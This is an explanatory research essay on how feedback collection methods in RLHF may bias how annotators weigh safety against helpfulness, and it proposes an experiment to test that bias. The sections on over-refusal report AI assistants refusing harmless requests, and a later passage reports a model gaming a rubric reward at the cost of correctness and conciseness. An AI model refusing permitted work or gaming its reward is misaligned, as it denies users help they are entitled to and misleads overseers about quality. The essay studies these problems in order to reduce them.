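Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so its reward is 0.3. A safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, and a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets 0.1, so training favours the overview. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

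With this formula, the reward depends on the percentage change in each score, so halving either one halves the reward. The number of helpfulness points needed to make up for a given loss of safety therefore varies. OpenAI set this trade-off when it chose the formula, and the safety score follows OpenAI's written policy. No step has a person choose the better answer overall, but annotators' judgments could still affect the balance indirectly if developers use them to train or check the two reward models.

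Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, with a language model as the grader. They trained two models that differed only in whether they used the old method or the new one. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer. It also raised helpfulness slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 on clearly malicious requests.

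The model could have made that last gain by refusing more constructively, without refusing less often, because the scale gave a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2 points and a useful alternative 3 points. Results for harmless requests are a better measure of needless refusals, and those improved only slightly.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on constructive refusals, which trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives when they refuse. Its own method changes how a model refuses requests, but not which ones it refuses.

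Other laboratories may still rely on something closer to a single preference. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They interpret this as balancing the two qualities implicitly. A prominence effect could influence the result if compliance is one consideration among several, but annotators' weights matter little if compliance is a strict requirement, because the policy then resolves the conflict.

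OpenAI's public policy combines firm rules with judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the company's guidance on model behaviour around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation, and harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

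A firm boundary works like Meta's threshold, since no amount of helpfulness justifies crossing it. Foreseeable consequences, however, have to be weighed, and a list of values doesn't determine how much a small risk should count against a useful answer. The examples in the Spec could show this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Mowshowitz also finds the new version similar to the old one in practice. The weighting in hard cases must then come partly from training. If human comparisons help to set it, the prominence effect could matter most in those cases.

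### Why else would an assistant refuse too much?

Needless refusals have several causes that don't depend on how annotators weigh qualities. The best documented is a poor mix of training examples. Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts that required refusals to those that required answers during reinforcement learning, and found a clear trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals.

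Some refusals are deliberate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, presents that version as covering all the reasons OpenAI wants its models to refuse. Under OpenAI's older rules on crime, models were to refuse anything that closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the newer rules, the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may now give a broad overview of common methods of car theft. A user who thought the earlier refusals were excessive was objecting to OpenAI's policy, not to a bias in its labels.

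Training a model to judge intent can also make its refusals depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same details in more suspicious wording. A stable preference for safety over helpfulness can't explain this difference, because the information was equally dangerous both times.

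Filters outside the assistant can cause refusals too. Bai and colleagues tested a method that flags requests that differ from ordinary requests for help. It scored a random harmful request higher than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time with no harmful examples to learn from, and 94% of the time with ten. A filter of this quality has to block some ordinary requests or let some harmful ones through, whatever the reward model has learned.

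AI graders can cause similar errors. When Mu and colleagues used smaller language models to grade the answers, the assistant refused more safe requests, and it refused fewer as the graders became larger. A company that replaces human comparisons with AI feedback could therefore still get an overcautious assistant.

Standard tests of over-refusal can't separate these causes. Many use questions that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Answering carries no risk, so a refusal is less helpful and no safer. Annotators face no trade-off here unless the word "kill" misleads them. In Mu and colleagues' study, the assistant trained on human labels refused 4.5% of such questions, while the one trained only on helpfulness data refused at most 0.5%. The first assistant's refusals show a problem with its safety training, but we can't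 tell from them how annotators weighed safety against helpfulness.

### What would single out the prominence effect?

The best evidence would come from borderline requests where the safer answer is clearly less helpful. If pairwise choice overweights the most important attribute, annotators who said in advance that avoiding harm matters more should choose the safer answer more often than overall scores of the same answers favour it. Annotators who put helpfulness first should choose it less often than the scores favour it. A poor data mix, a strict policy or an external filter might make an assistant overcautious, but none of them would make the gap between choices and scores change direction with the annotators' priorities.

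To test whether such a gap affects the assistant's behaviour, researchers would also have to train one assistant on the choices and another on the scores, with the same prompts, answers and training settings. Otherwise, a difference in refusals could have the same causes as in Mu and colleagues' study.

OpenAI already has part of the necessary data. Yuan and colleagues asked human reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts on illegal behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, chose the more helpful answer, and then chose the one that better balanced being helpful and avoiding harm. Most of the training methods above avoid overall choices like this last one, but Yuan and colleagues used it only to evaluate the models.

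In the controlled experiment, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the old one. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. They also preferred the new model on balance, but it did at least as well on both qualities, so these averages can't show whether prominence affected their choices.

Researchers could learn more from the individual comparisons by taking the pairs in which one answer had the higher safety rating and the other won on helpfulness, and counting how often the balance choice went to the safer answer. They could also check whether this happened more often when the safety gap was larger. If reviewers nearly always chose the safer answer, even when it was only slightly safer, they would seem to be following a rule that puts safety first.

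Other reviewers would still have to give each answer an overall score for comparison. The order of the questions also complicates the comparison, because reviewers who have just rated the safety of both answers, and whose instructions mention both helpfulness and harmlessness, may weigh the two qualities more evenly than annotators who only pick the better answer.

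## How could feedback be collected to detect or reduce the effect?

People tend to agree with each other more when they compare things than when they score them, which is a good reason for developers to keep using comparisons. But high agreement doesn't show that people weigh the qualities well, because they may all overweight the same one.

### Why agreement is not enough

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists judged 150 traditional Chinese paintings. Five specialists judged the 50 paintings of each kind, such as landscapes. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five criteria.

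The researchers turned each specialist's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate W, they added up the ranks that the five specialists gave each painting, then divided the spread of these totals by the largest possible spread. The totals are more spread out when the specialists agree, so identical rankings give a W of 1, while random rankings by five people average 0.2. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, which means that two specialists' rankings had an average correlation of about 0.74 when they compared paintings and 0.62 when they scored them.

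Part of this gap arises because comparisons provided more evidence. On each point, a specialist scored a painting once but judged it in about 24 comparisons. The researchers therefore also converted the scores into wins and ties for the same 612 pairs and checked agreement on single judgments. Agreement was still higher for comparisons, at 0.373 versus 0.306 for scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The specialists always scored first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Comparing also took them about 108 hours, versus 7 for scoring.

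A bias that annotators share can raise agreement between them. Suppose five annotators score the two ibuprofen answers, giving clarity 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 times the weight of accuracy. The answers tie when this relative weight is 0.67, so two annotators prefer answer A and three prefer B. If comparing the answers lowers every weight by 18%, as in the production-engineer problem, the weights run from 0.49 to 0.66 and all five annotators pick A. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that comparing had removed noise.

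This is probably not the main reason the painting specialists agreed more when comparing. On a related measure, the advantage of comparisons was largest for overall quality (0.275), where specialists have to weigh the other qualities against each other, but it was almost as large for artistic conception (0.258) and still 0.181 for colour. Researchers could use the same data to test for the prominence effect in judgements of paintings, though not of AI answers. They could estimate how much brush technique, colour, composition and conception each count towards overall quality in the scores and in the comparisons. They would also need to know which of the four the specialists consider most important.

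### Judging each quality separately

The most direct remedy is to have annotators judge each quality separately, as Coyne suggests, and to set the weights openly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate ratings for answers with both strengths and weaknesses, because people otherwise judge by whatever stands out. If developers need an overall verdict, they suggest telling annotators how to weigh the qualities, such as putting accuracy before fluency. But that instruction gives only an order of importance, so annotators may follow it by ignoring fluency. It would be safer to tell them how much fluency makes up for a given error.

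Separate judgments also keep more information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can work out which answer wins from judgments on each criterion, but can't recover those judgments from the winner. With separate scores, a developer can change θ later and recalculate every label without asking the annotators again.

Developers increasingly do this with rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt and label each one by importance. In one version of their method, an AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is

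$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a common mistake counts 0.9.

For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might list explaining the interaction as essential, referring the user to a pharmacist as important, and being easy to follow as optional, with a weight of 0.3 out of a total of 2.0 for the optional criterion. Answer A meets the first two criteria and scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. Answer B meets only the last and scores 0.3/2.0, or 0.15. Anyone who thinks clarity should count for more can see its weight and argue for a higher one, which isn't possible with a set of comparisons because they don't state the weights.

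Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge is given the criteria and their importance but returns a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, which they describe as more controllable but sometimes brittle. On a set of medical conversations, a small model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. But the judge again sets the weight of each criterion, and nobody can read off those weights.

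Explicit weights can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics it was negative, meaning the experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel rated as less necessary.

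Even if people correctly state how important each attribute is, their statements may not work as weights. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), weights based on official importance did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in two. A weight affects a comparison only in proportion to how much the answers differ on that attribute. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and clarity 0.5, but two answers differ by 0.1 in accuracy and 0.6 in clarity, then clarity contributes three times as much to the result.

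*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports better results from having a language model choose the more important criterion in each pair. Weights derived this way predicted preferences between answers up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did. This is encouraging if the preferences are sound, but if they overweight the primary attribute, weights with the same bias will predict them better. A developer therefore can't use this kind of test to check whether the bias is gone.

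A more serious problem is that a quality missing from the rubric has a weight of zero, which is a much larger distortion than an 18% change in one weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that improved by 1.07 points in completeness, on a scale from 1 to 7, after training on rubrics. It also lost 0.85 points in factual correctness, 2.91 in conciseness and 1.02 in overall quality, according to AI judges that did not see the rubric. The rubric rewarded the points an answer included but didn't penalise all the ways it could get worse.

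*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares answers during training to find criteria a rubric lacks, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. The method uses the comparisons only to find criteria, and the developer can set the weights separately.

Rating two answers separately on two qualities takes four judgments instead of one. Separate judgments also don't fully prevent one quality from influencing how people rate another. The crowd workers who marked irrelevant answers as less factual did so even though they were judging each kind of error separately.

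### Adding scores or strengths to comparisons

Developers can also combine comparisons with ratings. In the painting study, the comparisons set the order of the paintings, while a few paintings whose scores the specialists agreed on fixed the scale from 1 to 5. Two methods of calculation gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.995. Both used the same comparisons, though, so any excess weight on the primary attribute would affect both. The ratings in this method correct the scale but leave the weights mostly unchanged.

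Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness scores, then continued training it on comparisons. This raised accuracy on RewardBench slightly, to 94.1%, but the gain doesn't show which θ the model learned.

Asking annotators how much better one answer is seems unlikely to help, because in Fischer and Hawkins's experiments, strength-of-preference judgments favoured the primary attribute about as much as choices did. It could even strengthen the effect, depending on how developers use the ratings. Wang and colleagues got better results when they multiplied the training penalty for each pair by its strength rating, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". Under their guidelines, pairs decided by clarity or formatting then had the least influence on the model.

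*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) measures the strength of a preference by comparing it with another preference. With the published prompt, GPT-4.1 compares two pairs of answers and picks the pair in which the chosen answer is more clearly better. This is also a pairwise choice, so it may favour pairs with a large difference on the most important attribute.

Ratings of preference strength may be more useful for detecting the effect. If annotators favour the primary attribute only to break ties, their comparisons should disagree with their scores mainly on pairs where they call one response "slightly better". If comparing responses changes how they weight the attributes, the disagreement should also appear on some pairs with a clearer winner.

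### Changing the question or training the annotators

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can change how people compare options without changing what they value. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves across a grid toward a goal, paying for each move and collecting coins. They then saw pairs of short paths and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

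A player can judge a path by the points it collects or by how close its moves come to the best possible ones. These standards can conflict, since a path may collect a coin while heading away from the goal. The researchers tried three ways to steer people towards one standard or the other: displaying the relevant number beside each path, training people to calculate it, or changing the question. Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

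The table shows how often people's choices matched the standard that the researchers were aiming for, compared with a control group.

| Intervention | Points: control | Points: steered | Moves: control | Moves: steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the number | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
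| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number worked for both standards, but the researchers could do this only because they knew the right values, which developers of AI assistants usually don't. Training also worked, although its effect on judging moves did not carry over to a new game. Participants in that group found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. Asking a new question raised the match between choices and the points standard by about 10 percentage points but did not improve the match with the other standard. In a further experiment, where some moves had random results, new questions did not significantly change how well choices matched the intended standard.

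The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treated each choice as separate evidence, although nine people made all 437 choices in one group, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Steering people towards a standard also didn't always produce a better reward model. When people were trained on the points standard, the rewards learned from their choices often led to poor play, apparently because the data lacked certain kinds of pairs.

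Nobody has tried these interventions against the prominence effect, and choosing between paths in a game is quite different from choosing between medical answers, but they would be easy to adapt. An interface could ask which answer would leave the user better off, considering both what it gets right and how much of it the user would understand, instead of asking which is better. In training, annotators could practise on pairs with a known trade-off and get feedback, as participants in the game did. This would teach them the developer's weights, so it suits a developer who wants annotators to apply a policy, but not one who wants to learn what people want.

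### Ratings are not a clean baseline

If comparisons and ratings give different results, at least one of them depends on the method, but the ratings may be the unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 cases in PRISM where the same person scored practically the same answer to the same prompt twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.

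They then studied a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. They called an annotator inconsistent if that person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. In simulated panels of five, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority verdicts.

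If unreliable annotators only added random noise, removing them shouldn't move the average in one direction. But the result doesn't show that the stricter ratings are the genuine ones, because an annotator who distinguishes harmless prompts about privacy from dangerous ones will give more varied ratings than one who calls them all harmful. Some reversals may also come from having fewer annotators, since keeping only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

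Researchers should check how stable the ratings are before using them to judge comparisons. The simplest check is to show annotators some answers a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Adding reworded versions of some items would raise the cost by 15–25%, and a thorough retest would raise it by more than 50%.

### The missing experiment

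Wu points out that RLHF assumes preferences don't depend on the method used to collect them. To test whether the prominence effect violates this assumption, researchers need to control the qualities of the answers, measure how important each quality is in advance, and use a separate group of people for each task.

Researchers could start with factual questions, such as ones about medicines, and write several answers to each. The answers to a question would have the same length and formatting and differ only in clarity and number of errors. Test readers would score each answer's clarity from 0 to 10. Everyone in the main experiment would see these scores and a list of each answer's errors, because otherwise people who overlook an error would seem not to care about accuracy.

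Before anyone sees an answer, a separate group would read each question and divide 100 points between accuracy and clarity. The researchers would keep questions on which most of the group clearly favours one attribute, including some that favour accuracy and some that favour clarity. Accuracy would probably come first for a question about drug interactions, and clarity might come first for a request to explain rainbows to a six-year-old.

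The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of four tasks: choice, matching, joint rating (with both answers in view) or separate rating (one answer at a time, with answers to other questions in between). Ratings would run from 0 to 100, which avoids most of the ties that complicate existing studies. Participants in the rating groups could also look at a few reference answers for different scores, as the painting specialists did.

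In the matching task, suppose answer A has one error and a clarity score of 4, while answer B has a clarity score of 7. Participants state how many errors would make B only as good as A. Someone who writes 4 accepts three more errors for 3 more points of clarity, so a point of clarity is worth one error (θ = 1). Someone who writes 2 has a θ of 1/3. If B actually has three errors, the answers tie at a θ of 2/3, so the first person favours B and the second favours A. Half of the matching group should fill in a clarity score instead, so that anchoring would push the two halves' θ values in opposite directions.

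In the other three groups, researchers can estimate θ from how people respond to different pairs. Let $\Delta x$ be A's lead in accuracy, counted in errors avoided, and $\Delta y$ its lead in clarity. For choices, they would fit

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(b(\Delta x + \theta \Delta y)\big)$$

and for ratings

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = b(\Delta x + \theta \Delta y) + \text{noise}$$

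The number $b$ reflects how strongly people respond and, for ratings, how widely they spread their scores. It can differ between groups without affecting θ, so noisier ratings wouldn't be mistaken for a prominence effect. For questions on which clarity is primary, $x$ and $y$ swap places. The pairs must combine small and large leads in both attributes, which would also show whether some people ignore the secondary one completely.

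### How many people would it take?

Suppose the answer that is better on the primary attribute wins 62% of the time in choice and 50% in separate ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.50 \times 0.50)}{(0.62 - 0.50)^2} \approx 265$$

independent responses. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Four groups and two kinds of question make 2,120 responses.

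That may be optimistic, since earlier experiments found gaps of 0 to 17 points between choices and ratings. For the pair above, if $b$ is 1, a rise from 50% to 62% means θ falls from 0.67 to about 0.50, which is a weight ratio of 0.76. With a ratio of 0.9, the share would rise only to 55%, and each group would need about 1,560 responses.

Several responses from one person are not independent, so the researchers would need more responses in total. If each participant judges 20 pairs and their responses have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers need 2.9 times as many (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 770 per group for the 12-point gap, which they could get from 39 people per group. They should also use many different questions, because a result from three or four could depend on the details of those answers.

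### What would confirm or refute the prediction?

The main comparison is between choice and separate rating, and researchers should fix it before collecting data.

| Result | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| θ is lower in choice than in separate rating for both kinds of question | Confirms the prediction |
| θ is lower in choice than in matching, but the same in choice and both ratings | The prominence effect occurs with AI answers, but switching to scores won't reduce it |
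| θ is practically the same in all four groups | Refutes the prediction for these answers |
| θ is higher in choice than in separate rating for both kinds of question | Contradicts the prediction |
| Accuracy gains weight in choice even when people consider clarity more important | Something other than importance, such as how easy accuracy is to judge alone, causes the gap |
| Choice and joint rating agree, but separate rating differs | Seeing the answers together matters more than picking a winner |

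A statistically insignificant result would not refute the prediction, because a small experiment could easily miss a modest effect. The researchers should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. They might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the weight ratio to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, which would probably take far more than 265 responses per group.

Annotators don't normally get a list of errors, so the researchers should then repeat the choice and separate-rating tasks without the error lists and clarity scores. If accuracy has less influence on the results of both tasks than before, people are missing errors. If its influence falls more in separate ratings, seeing a second answer helps people find errors, and developers who switched to separate scores would lose that help.
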